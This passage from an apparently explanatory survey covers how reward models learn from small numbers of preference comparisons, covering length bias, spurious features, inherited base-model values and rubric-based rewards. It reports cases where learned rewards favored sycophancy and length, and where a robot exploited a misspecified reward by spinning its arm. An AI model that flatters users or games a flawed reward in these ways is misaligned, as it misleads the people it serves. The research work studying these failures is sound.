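The smallest M in the experiments was 600 comparisons, which meant two prompts and a single update of the weights. Larger values of M also brought more prompts and more updates, so the curve can't separate their effects from the effect of more comparisons. Extending the curve to 100 comparisons would also require deciding whether they come from one prompt or from a hundred.

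This design does have one advantage for studying early training. The learning rate was constant and the prompts always arrived in the same order, so the 600-comparison model is also what a longer run would have produced after its first update.

| | Reward model | Source of labels | Test | Smallest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 type, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Gold reward model | Loss, and gold score after optimization | Under 2,000 |
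| Tao and colleagues | Small network on a fixed 8-billion-parameter model | People | Gold score, best of 16 | 100 |
| Shen and colleagues | Small networks on fixed models of 2 to 8 billion parameters | Gold reward models | Order of 500 answers, and gold score of the best | Rounds of 125 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | All weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | People | Agreement with the majority, and benchmarks | About 580 |
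| Aouad and colleagues | All weights of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Gold reward model | Peak gold score, best of up to 8,192 | 600 |

These curves can't be combined into one, because no two of the studies used the same models, labels and test. Only the Kaufmann study reports ordinary pairwise accuracy on human labels. The Gao and Aouad studies each used a gold reward model both to label the training data and to grade the results, so a reward model that copied the gold model's biases would appear to be improving.

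### Why simulated robots need fewer labels

In simulated control tasks, a judge watches two short clips of a robot's movement and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, showed that hundreds of these comparisons could be enough for such tasks.

The main reason is probably that few features are relevant. The state of a simple simulated robot is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and good performance may depend mostly on one or two of them. If a reward is a weighted sum of p features, the model has only p weights to find. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in the best case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen recordings of behavior are enough to find them.

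The proof relies on graded comparisons, which record how much better one recording is than the other. Each graded comparison gives an equation for the weights, and with p features, p + 1 recordings can supply the p independent equations needed. That means 20 comparisons for 20 features, or 4,096 for the 4,096 features in the hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An ordinary label records only which recording won, which narrows down the weights much less than an equation does, so more comparisons are needed. Errors in the labels increase that number further.

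Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues show that a reward model can learn quickly when there are few features. They gave each artificial item 20 random attributes and scored it with a randomly generated neural network. The simulated judge made mistakes in about 8% of comparisons. A small network ranked 71.6% of new pairs correctly after training on 25 comparisons, and 76.9% after training on 50. The earlier calculation, with 4,096 independent, equally large features, gave only about 52% after one step on a hundred comparisons.

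Clean labels are also part of the reason. Most of the experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control, used labels computed from the true reward. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and choosing comparisons cleverly did no better than choosing them at random. A few hundred human judgments may therefore not be enough, even when the number of features is small.

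Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 72% accuracy with 580 comparisons. It has thousands of features, so the useful ones must stand out in its hidden state for so few comparisons to be enough.

### What the strength of a preference adds

An ordinary label treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues' paper introduces, tries to get more out of each comparison by adding information about strength. It sorts a small group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to give them margins in the same order. For a strong preference with margin m₁ and a weak one with margin m₂, the model assigns the observed order the probability

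exp(m₁) / (exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + 1) × exp(m₂) / (exp(m₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero. This comparison always comes last, which pushes the real margins above zero. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(margin), the usual Bradley–Terry rule.

When all margins are zero, ordinary training gives every comparison a weight of ½ in the update. This formula gives the strong preference a weight of ⅔ and the weak one ⅙. The first update therefore depends four times as much on the strong preference as on the weak one, which helps if strong preferences contain fewer mistakes.

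In the simulations with 20 attributes, ResponseRank used simulated response times as its measure of preference strength, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Models that used real response times from MultiPref did worse than ordinary training, scoring 47.2% against 52.6% on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. This may be because the recorded times included other work, such as writing justifications. Models that instead used people's answers about whether their preference was clear or slight scored 53.2%, too small an improvement over ordinary training to be statistically reliable.

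The best signal was agreement among the four people who judged each comparison. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score to 55.6% and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. This saves money only if the developer already has the extra judgments, because 70 comparisons with four judgments each require 280 judgments, while ordinary training would need 100.

The advantage was also less consistent in the smallest sample. With about 580 comparisons, the agreement signal raised accuracy on MultiPref to 73.2%, but the RewardBench 2 score was 30.0%, below the 33.2% from three passes of ordinary training. Whether information about strength would help a language-model reward model at 100 comparisons is an open question.

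### Equal accuracy, different features

In the same experiments, accuracy on MultiPref stayed flat in one case while the model improved on another benchmark. With three passes over the data, ordinary training reached 71.0% on MultiPref with about 580 comparisons and 70.9% with ten times as many. Over the same range, the RewardBench 2 score rose from 33.2% to 52.6%. Most questions in that benchmark require picking the one good answer among four, so guessing would score around 25%. Much of what the model learned from the smaller sample helped it predict MultiPref's judges but didn't carry over to other prompts and answers.

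Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that longer training taught the model the transferable skill of recognizing off-topic answers but also overfit it to other patterns in the data. This is a guess, because they didn't measure which features the models used. The two effects could cancel out in the MultiPref score but still show up in a test with different prompts.

A model's accuracy can reveal little about which features it rewards, as the 100-pair example from the previous section shows. A model that rewards only length is right 60% of the time. A model that rewards only correctness is right on 18 of the 20 pairs in which correctness differs and has to guess on the other 80, so it is right about 58% of the time. A developer who chose the more accurate model on a test set like this one would choose the model that ignores correctness.

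## How much of a small sample's success comes from pretraining

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 72% accuracy with only 580 comparisons, which suggests that it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. If so, a small sample creates few new features and mainly sets the weights on features the network already has.

The earlier calculation, which gave only 52% after one step on 100 pairs, assumed 4,096 equally large features. With the same 100 labels, the result would rise to 69% if pretraining had made the features for length and correctness three times as large as the rest, and to 92% if it had made them five times as large.

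A hundred comparisons also give the model little chance to learn new features. With 16 comparisons per batch, one pass through the data gives six full updates. More passes would change the network more, but a linear head on the pretrained features can already fit any hundred labels, so the model can improve its fit without improving its features.

### Looking inside a finished reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something recognizable in the text, such as a web address or an apology. Researchers can delete one direction from the hidden state and measure how the reward model's score changes.

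One analysis of this kind covered about 32,000 directions in each of six layers of a reward model built on GPT-J, an early open language model. Deleting a direction that responded to "I don't know" raised the score of an answer containing that phrase. Other directions responded to polite exchanges. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and conceding that the user had been right also raised it.

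A language model needs to recognize all of these patterns to predict ordinary text, so GPT-J probably represented them before it saw any comparisons. The analysis doesn't establish this, because it examined the model only after training on many thousands of comparisons. A stronger test would look for the same directions in GPT-J before and after that training. The researchers also chose directions using the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, which favors obvious features over subtle ones. Deleting a direction often explained only part of a score difference, so the dictionary missed some of what the model uses.

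### Fitting a few weights to frozen features

A more direct test is to prevent the small sample from changing any features. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with simulated users. The researchers defined 13 simple properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property. A group of these users labelled about 60,000 training comparisons. The researchers trained the language model Gemma 1.1 2B on these comparisons, learning 32 features shared by all users and a separate set of 32 weights for each user. For a new user, they froze the features and fitted only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression.

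With ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Ten comparisons can distinguish at most 1,024 of the 8,192 possible users, so the sample was too small to identify every combination of tastes, but it was enough to set useful weights.

However, refitting the last layer to ten comparisons gave no improvement when the features came from an ordinary reward model. That model had the same pretrained starting point and training comparisons, but its training ignored which user had supplied each label. Pretraining on text therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model's features failed to capture the differences between users. If half the users like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't predict the pooled labels, so training doesn't push the network to keep length prominent in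 its features.

The number of free weights may also have contributed. The ordinary model's last layer has about 2,000 weights, against 32 in the successful method. In the 100-pair example, each irrelevant feature added an accidental error of about 0.1 to the margin, while length and correctness together contributed 0.36. The errors partly cancel, so m of them add up to about 0.1 × √m. Cutting the number of free weights shrinks that total and leaves the 0.36 unchanged:

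| Features with free weights | Irrelevant features that look at least as predictive as length | Chance of preferring the longer, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 on average | 96% |
| 32 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 89 | 5 | 65% |
| 4,096 | 233 | 52% |

The calculation assumes that the shorter list of features still includes length and correctness. If the list omits correctness and none of its features correlate with it, no number of comparisons will teach the model to reward correctness. Using a small set of features therefore requires a strong assumption about what judges care about.

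### Learning from other people's comparisons

In the successful version of the Gemma experiment, the ten comparisons benefited from 60,000 earlier ones by other users. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested a similar step, preference model pretraining, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They first trained the model on comparisons built from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes and from Wikipedia edits, then on the comparisons they cared about. The first stage reduced the amount of later data needed, and the team tested it with as few as 500 comparisons. WorldPM's much larger preference training also helps more when later data is scarce.

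Hejna and Sadigh applied a related idea to robots in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022). They used meta-learning, which trains a model on many earlier tasks to find starting weights that need only a few updates on a new one. In simulated manipulation tasks, this cut the feedback needed for a new task by a factor of 20. That figure excludes the data from the earlier tasks.

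*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses similar methods to adapt a reward model to one person. It represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards learned from other users. The researchers fitted weights for each of 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons, then used those weights to tailor answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. The volunteers chose the tailored answer over the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

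The base rewards in that experiment all came from simulated users with tastes such as a preference for short answers. Some of the tailored answers may have won because of changes that most people would like, not because the model had learned anything about a particular volunteer. Tests with simulated users give clearer evidence that sharing helps. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many comparisons to perform as well. With 40 comparisons per user, using more than six base rewards helped little.

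Gains are much smaller when the test uses real people's recorded choices. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in *One Adapts to Any*. In PRISM, people gave feedback on chatbot answers in an average of six conversations each. The other dataset contained comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons available to adapt to each new user. The method took features from an existing reward model and used meta-learning to find two base rewards and good starting weights. It then adjusted only the weights for each new user, in a single step.

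| Accuracy for new users | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Its features, trained on many users' pooled comparisons | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Its features, adapted to each user | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| A newer reward model's features, adapted to each user | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most of the improvement came from learning what the users had in common. Adapting to individuals added 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on the Reddit data, and better features added another 0.3 and 0.6. When the team fitted each user's weights without the meta-learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the non-personalized model. *PerSPL* (2026) is also motivated by the scarcity of labels per person, and supplements each user's few comparisons with a shared pool of unlabelled answers.

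The simulated users in the Gemma experiment were easier to learn from than real people, because their choices followed exactly from 13 tastes. Real people make mistakes, and a few base rewards may not describe their preferences well. The results are good evidence that the mechanism can work, but they probably overstate how much ten comparisons reveal about a real person.

### Turning comparisons into written criteria

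Some methods leave the network's weights unchanged and use a small sample to write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needed only 70 comparisons. For each one, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the label, and a judge model applies them to the same two answers. If the judge chooses the wrong answer, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The method then combines the criteria from all the comparisons and drops those that add little to the others. The team grouped the roughly 60 that remained under five headings.

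The rubric raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a chat model from Alibaba, from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Its weights didn't change, so the model must already have had the knowledge needed to apply the criteria. Putting five of the raw comparisons into the prompt as examples lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 72.6%. Xie, Huang and colleagues say that a weak judge remains limited by its own reasoning ability, even with a good rubric.

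It is less clear how much of the gain came from the 70 comparisons. A human-written prompt for a different benchmark raised Qwen3-8B to 78.9% without using any of them. With the larger Qwen3-32B, this prompt scored 83.2% and the rubric scored 82.3%. But the rubric averaged higher over four benchmarks, by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one.

The source of the comparisons made little difference either. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with criteria from human-labelled pairs and 80.5% with criteria from AI-labelled pairs. The human and AI judges may share the same broad standards, or the language model that wrote the criteria may have supplied most of the content itself. Repeating the procedure with the labels swapped would help distinguish these explanations.

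*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) extends the approach to generated images. It uses 256 comparisons to produce a weighted rubric of 20 criteria, again without training a neural reward model.

### How a rubric can end up rewarding sycophancy

A weighted rubric can also give each answer a score, like an ordinary reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built one from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave. A language model turned it into 329 criteria. The researchers kept 89, mainly those on which the test answers differed enough to be informative. Another language model grades an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades.

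The researchers had a language model rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted the 89 weights to 800 of its rankings. They did this with three models. When Gemma 3 12B did the grading and ranking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

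The simplest explanation is that Gemma's own rankings favored sycophantic answers. If two answers differ only by one point in sycophancy, and the more sycophantic one wins 58% of the time, the best-fitting weight is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. A criterion's name doesn't affect the fit, so a bad behavior gets a positive weight whenever it helps predict the labels.

This can happen even with a judge who dislikes sycophancy, such as one who places a weight of 1 on warmth and −0.2 on sycophancy. In this example, the differences in each have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. With accurate grades and enough data, the fit recovers both weights. But if the grader's random errors about warmth are as large as the real differences, the warmth grade captures only part of the warmth the judge liked, and sycophancy becomes a second, indirect measure of it. In the linearized equations,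 the weight on warmth falls to 0.39 and the weight on sycophancy becomes +0.17. More comparisons wouldn't correct this, because the errors are in the grades.

A rubric's advantage is that a developer can see and change such a weight. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring answers and trained language models on them. The resulting models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers also refitted the rubric with a rule that undesirable behaviors can't have positive weights. This prevents a reward for sycophancy but doesn't guarantee a penalty, since the weight can still be zero.

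A rubric can also make a bias harder to learn. One of the 89 criteria measures whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender it favors. The team altered the labels on job recommendations so that stereotypical answers won more often. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to language models trained with their scores, whereas the rubric passed on very little. The comparison was not quite equal, because the team trained the ordinary reward models on 400 job comparisons with altered labels but fitted the rubric to 200 of them and 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects.

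### What reward models inherit from their base model

A reward model that relies on existing features also relies on how its particular language model represents the world. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each one to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about agency (individual achievement), such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones favored words about communion (relationships), such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any reward training.

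The ten models had different training data, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. Over two passes through a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 64,000 comparisons, and then stabilized without closing. In runs on datasets of different sizes, overcoming most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more.

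Even after 100,000 comparisons, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma. Another pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model's behavior.

The researchers saved their first checkpoint after 16,000 comparisons, so we don't know how large the gap is after a hundred. A new reward head has random weights and needn't favor either kind of word. The inherited leaning probably emerges as the first comparisons put weight on features that Llama and Gemma represent differently. A hundred comparisons about cooking or code would provide almost no direct evidence about the relative value of love and success, but the model would still rank those words using whatever features the comparisons had taught it to reward.

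Neither ranking is clearly wrong, but the difference comes from the base model rather than the judges. The base model's influence also complicates the test for sampling accidents. If a developer draws a new hundred comparisons and retrains from the same language model, an inherited leaning will probably return and could be mistaken for a stable preference of the judges. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons, but starting from a different base model, would help reveal the mistake.

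## Experiments on which features are learned first

The mathematics predicts that a reward model will at first rely most on features that often differ between two answers and that its base model represents with large numbers. Length probably has both properties. Several experiments support parts of this prediction.

### Length in three sets of comparisons

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Meta's early language model Llama-7B on three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful for the rejected one, so nobody compared them.

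The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To find out how much the trained models relied on length, the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and correlated length with score within each group. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | about 18,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
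| Labels matched by always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary training: accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Ordinary training: correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced data: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Length-balanced data: correlation with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Random pairing: accuracy | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Random pairing: correlation with length | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

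A correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so these numbers don't show that training exaggerated a slight preference. If a model rewarded only length and scored the longer answer just 0.23 higher, which fits a 55.7% preference, its scores would still correlate almost perfectly with length. The correlation of 0.72 is better evidence that the WebGPT model had learned little besides length. Its square is 0.52, so length accounts for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt.

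Training a language model against the WebGPT reward model increased its average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among answers of similar length. The share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the answers of a model trained with this formula to those of the original language model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges weren't just choosing longer answers, because the longest of eight ordinary samples won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

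Pretraining may make length easy for a reward model to use, but whether the model favors long or short answers depends on the labels. When the team trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often the safest answer.

### What balancing the data removes

If the imbalance in the labels causes the length preference, removing the imbalance should remove the preference. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped some of the pairs where it was longer until the numbers matched.

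Balancing makes the mean feature difference for length approximately zero. In the linear model, the resting-point equation Σθ = 2μ then implies that the average product of the margin and the length difference is zero too. A fully trained linear model should therefore show no correlation between score differences and length differences on its training pairs, even if some useful features correlate with length. The WebGPT and Stack models came close to this on new answers, with correlations of −0.13 and −0.09, but the RLCD model still had a correlation of 0.62.

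Singhal and colleagues suspect that a few easy pairs can make length dominate training even in balanced data. Another explanation is that the test answers differed from the training answers. The prediction of zero correlation applies to the balanced training pairs, in which different instructions produced the two answers, but the test used eight ordinary answers from one language model. For example, a reward model might have learned to reward visible effort, which could be unrelated to length in the balanced pairs but strongly related to it in ordinary answers. Measuring the correlation on the balanced pairs would help decide between these explanations.

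Balancing also lowered accuracy on all three datasets, and the WebGPT model fell almost to chance. The original WebGPT model had probably learned few features other than length that predicted the labels. The loss of data can hardly explain the drop, since balancing removed only about 11% of the WebGPT pairs if longer answers won more often at every length difference. The Stack model still reached 61.9% without relying on length, so it did learn other predictive features from its comparisons.

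Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a legitimate preference for fuller answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing again reduced the correlation with length and overall accuracy. Balancing also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which judges wanted the longer answer.

A different change to the data worked better. The researchers added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was labeled better than a preferred answer to some other question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy. The added pairs reward relevance. They may also counteract the length preference directly, because rejected answers tend to be shorter and they win in these pairs.

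### Following each pair through training

Singhal and colleagues also recorded the margin of every training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed close to zero, which means the models learned little from most pairs. The team then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one. The share rose steadily with the margin, from less than half of the pairs the model got confidently wrong to more than half of those it got confidently right.

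This is strong evidence that the models' confident predictions depended on length, but weaker evidence about how that happened. Any model that relies mainly on length will give its largest margins, right or wrong, to pairs that differ greatly in length, whether it learned about length in the first hundred comparisons or the last.

The researchers excluded the first pass from this analysis because its margins were noisy. By the second pass, even the WebGPT model had seen about 18,000 comparisons. The analysis therefore doesn't cover the first hundred pairs, and it can't show whether the models learned length before other features.

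### Behaviors that are easy to tell apart

Im and Li measured the speed of learning more directly. They used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B a series of personas, each defined by 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that don't. They asked the model whether each statement was something it would say, and the preferred answer was "Yes" for statements that fit the persona and "No" for the others. They call a persona more distinguishable if the model's hidden states for the two groups of statements are farther apart on average.

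Across five personas, the training loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". Im and Li saw this pattern whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network, and again with Mistral-7B, a language model from another company. In the whole-network runs, the model made one pass through at most 1,000 statements per persona, so their loss curves cover an unusually early part of training.

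The effect is stronger when a model learns two behaviors at once. The first update follows the average of the two mean differences, and its benefit to each behavior depends on how well that average aligns with the behavior's own difference. If the two differences are at right angles and one is three times as large as the other, the first update improves the margins for the larger one nine times as much, because the larger difference contributes three times as much to the update and its margins are three times as sensitive to change in its direction. In Im and Li's joint runs, the loss fell faster for the behavior that their formula predicted would be learned faster, and the gap between the two losses was wider when the predicted advantage was larger.

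These experiments didn't vary distinguishability on its own. Personas also differ in how clearly their statements are written and how familiar they are from pretraining, and five personas are too few to separate these effects. The task also differs from a typical comparison because the two answers are always "Yes" and "No", and the useful information is in the prompt. In a reward model, the quantity corresponding to distinguishability is the distance between the average hidden states of preferred and rejected answers.

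Im and Li also trained models on reversed labels. A model that had already learned a persona through DPO learned the reversed preferences faster than the original Llama-2-7B did, because the first round of training had moved the two groups of statements farther apart. A strong early preference can therefore be quick to undo when later data directly contradict it. Later data would rarely contradict a preference for length this way, since the longer answer wins more often than not in most preference datasets.

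### Predictive features and available features

Researchers have long studied why image and text classifiers rely on one useful feature rather than another. This is hard to determine because a feature can have an advantage either by predicting the labels more reliably or by being easier for the network to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called these properties predictivity and availability and varied them separately.

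Their artificial data had two classes and two features. The sign of the core feature matched the class 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was usually less reliable, and at most equally reliable. The researchers mixed both features into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. The comparison is needed because using a less reliable feature can be correct when it adds information.

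When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. They also preferred a less predictive feature, the shortcut, when it was sufficiently more available. In one set of runs, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its contribution was 64 times as large as the other feature's. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut more than shallow ones did.

Linear models showed little of this bias, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a reward head, where doubling the numbers that represent length speeds up learning at first but makes no difference by the end. Networks with nonlinear layers kept the bias after training. Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this contrast for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions. If reward models behave the same way, the early advantage of length would fade if developers train just the head and train it to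 completion, but could last if they train the whole network.

A second experiment used pictures of a circle and a square, with the color of each shape carrying one feature. An image classifier depended more on the feature carried by the larger shape, even when that feature was less reliable. Length and formatting may have a similar advantage in text, because they affect the whole answer, while a factual error may occupy a single word.

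These experiments measured which features trained networks relied on, not the order in which the networks learned them. The link to order comes from theory. Very wide networks behave approximately like kernel regression, a simpler method that fits some patterns in the data much faster than others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses this approximation to study shortcuts. In its experiments, the labels that networks had learned were more available than the correct labels, and strengthening a shortcut in images of handwritten digits made it even more available.

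For a linear reward model, results about classifiers apply directly to comparisons, as they did for gradient starvation. However, learning depends on how available the difference between the two answers is. An answer's topic may be the easiest feature to read from its hidden state, but the two answers in a pair seldom differ in topic.

The effect sizes in Hermann and colleagues' experiments don't transfer to reward models, because their networks had to learn from scratch how to extract each feature, while a reward model starts with features from pretraining. Nobody knows whether length is 2 or 64 times as available as correctness in a typical language model. The ratio presumably depends on the model and the subject, and correctness may be much easier to detect in a simple factual answer than in a long proof.

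### Tests with a known true reward

Human labels make it hard to tell how much of a reward model's reliance on length is a mistake. Simulated tasks avoid this problem because researchers choose the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) recorded simulated robots performing tasks with varying skill, labelled pairs of recordings using the true reward, and trained small reward networks on the labels. They then trained a new robot to maximize the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded.

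| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target: test accuracy | 93.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% | |
| Reaching a target: success | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient: test accuracy | 89.1% | 96.0% | 97.6% | |
| Feeding a patient: success | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch: test accuracy | 86.9% | 91.8% | 92.8% | |
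| Scratching an itch: success | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models ranked new pairs of recordings very accurately, but the robots trained with them mostly failed. In these three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot above the successful one, so the failures came from the reward rather than the robot's training.

The feeding task shows why more data may not help. In almost every recording, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position relative to the mouth instead of a shorter distance between them. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. Further recordings made in the same way contain few examples that could correct this data bias. Success improved with more comparisons but remained far below that of the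 robot trained on the true reward.

In the reaching task, the robot learned to spin its arm. Faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the training data, and spinning took that pattern to an extreme. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, the robot performed far better, but the model's test accuracy improved only slightly. A small weight on an irrelevant feature can thus have little effect on accuracy when the model is tested on ordinary pairs.

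One additional task, HalfCheetah, gave a different result. Its running robot earns its true reward almost entirely from forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward wrongly scored a poor runner above a good one, 1,608 to 1,101. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good runner higher. The early error looks like a sampling accident that faded with more data. The 780 comparisons were all the possible pairs of only 40 recordings, so accidental patterns had a good chance of surviving.

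These networks were small and had no pretraining, and even the smallest dataset had nearly 800 comparisons. The results therefore provide little evidence about how quickly a language model would make such mistakes. But they show that a sampling accident and a data bias can look equally harmless when accuracy is tested on similar pairs.

### Adding a spurious feature to the training data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) controlled the spurious feature instead of the true reward. They built nine datasets of arithmetic problems, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. In some datasets, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date or a particular word that the rejected answers lacked. In others, the preferred answers were restricted to a narrow range, such as numbers from 1 to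 5. The researchers made two versions of each dataset, one with the spurious pattern in 10% of the pairs and one with it in 90%.

They trained three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three methods. Besides DPO, they tested supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred answers, and KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. Raising the spurious share from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy. When every preferred answer with the pattern was "no answer", accuracy on document questions dropped sharply. On arithmetic, DPO and KTO did about as well at 90% as at 10%, or slightly better, and they outperformed supervised fine-tuning. On most of the document questions they did worse, scoring roughly 30–34% compared with 40–48% for supervised fine-tuning.

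The models may have learned the spurious feature even though their arithmetic scores stayed stable. A model can learn to include the word "number" in every solution and still calculate correctly. Accuracy falls only when the learned pattern prevents a correct answer, as "no answer" always does when the document contains the answer. Measuring the preference itself would require comparing the DPO scores of two solutions that are identical except for the word. Shuieh and colleagues also tested only finished models, so their results don't show which features were learned first.

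### How sensitivity to shortcuts changes during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares answers in roughly this way while a reward model is still training. It uses simple rules to make plainer versions of the preferred answer in each comparison, for instance by removing headings, repetition or overconfident phrases, while supposedly keeping the meaning the same. If the margin changes a lot when a plainer version replaces the original, the model is relying on style for that pair. The sensitivity score is the average size of this change plus a penalty for each plainer version that scores below the rejected answer. DynaCF gives sensitive pairs less weight in training, down to a minimum of a tenth.

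The team tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy pairs, and the incorrect answer is in the Hard pairs. A reward model that Liu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way from Qwen3-4B was right on 91.3% of the Easy pairs and 41.3% of the Hard ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report a similar gap for a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, at 87.6% and 42.4%. Both models did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs.

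For evidence about early training, the most useful comparison is between different times of measuring sensitivity.

| When the team measured sensitivity | RM-Bench overall | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Repeatedly, at the longest interval tested | 70.6% | 44.1% |
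| Repeatedly, at the shortest interval tested | 72.6% | 48.4% |
| At every step after the warm-up | 73.1% | 50.0% |

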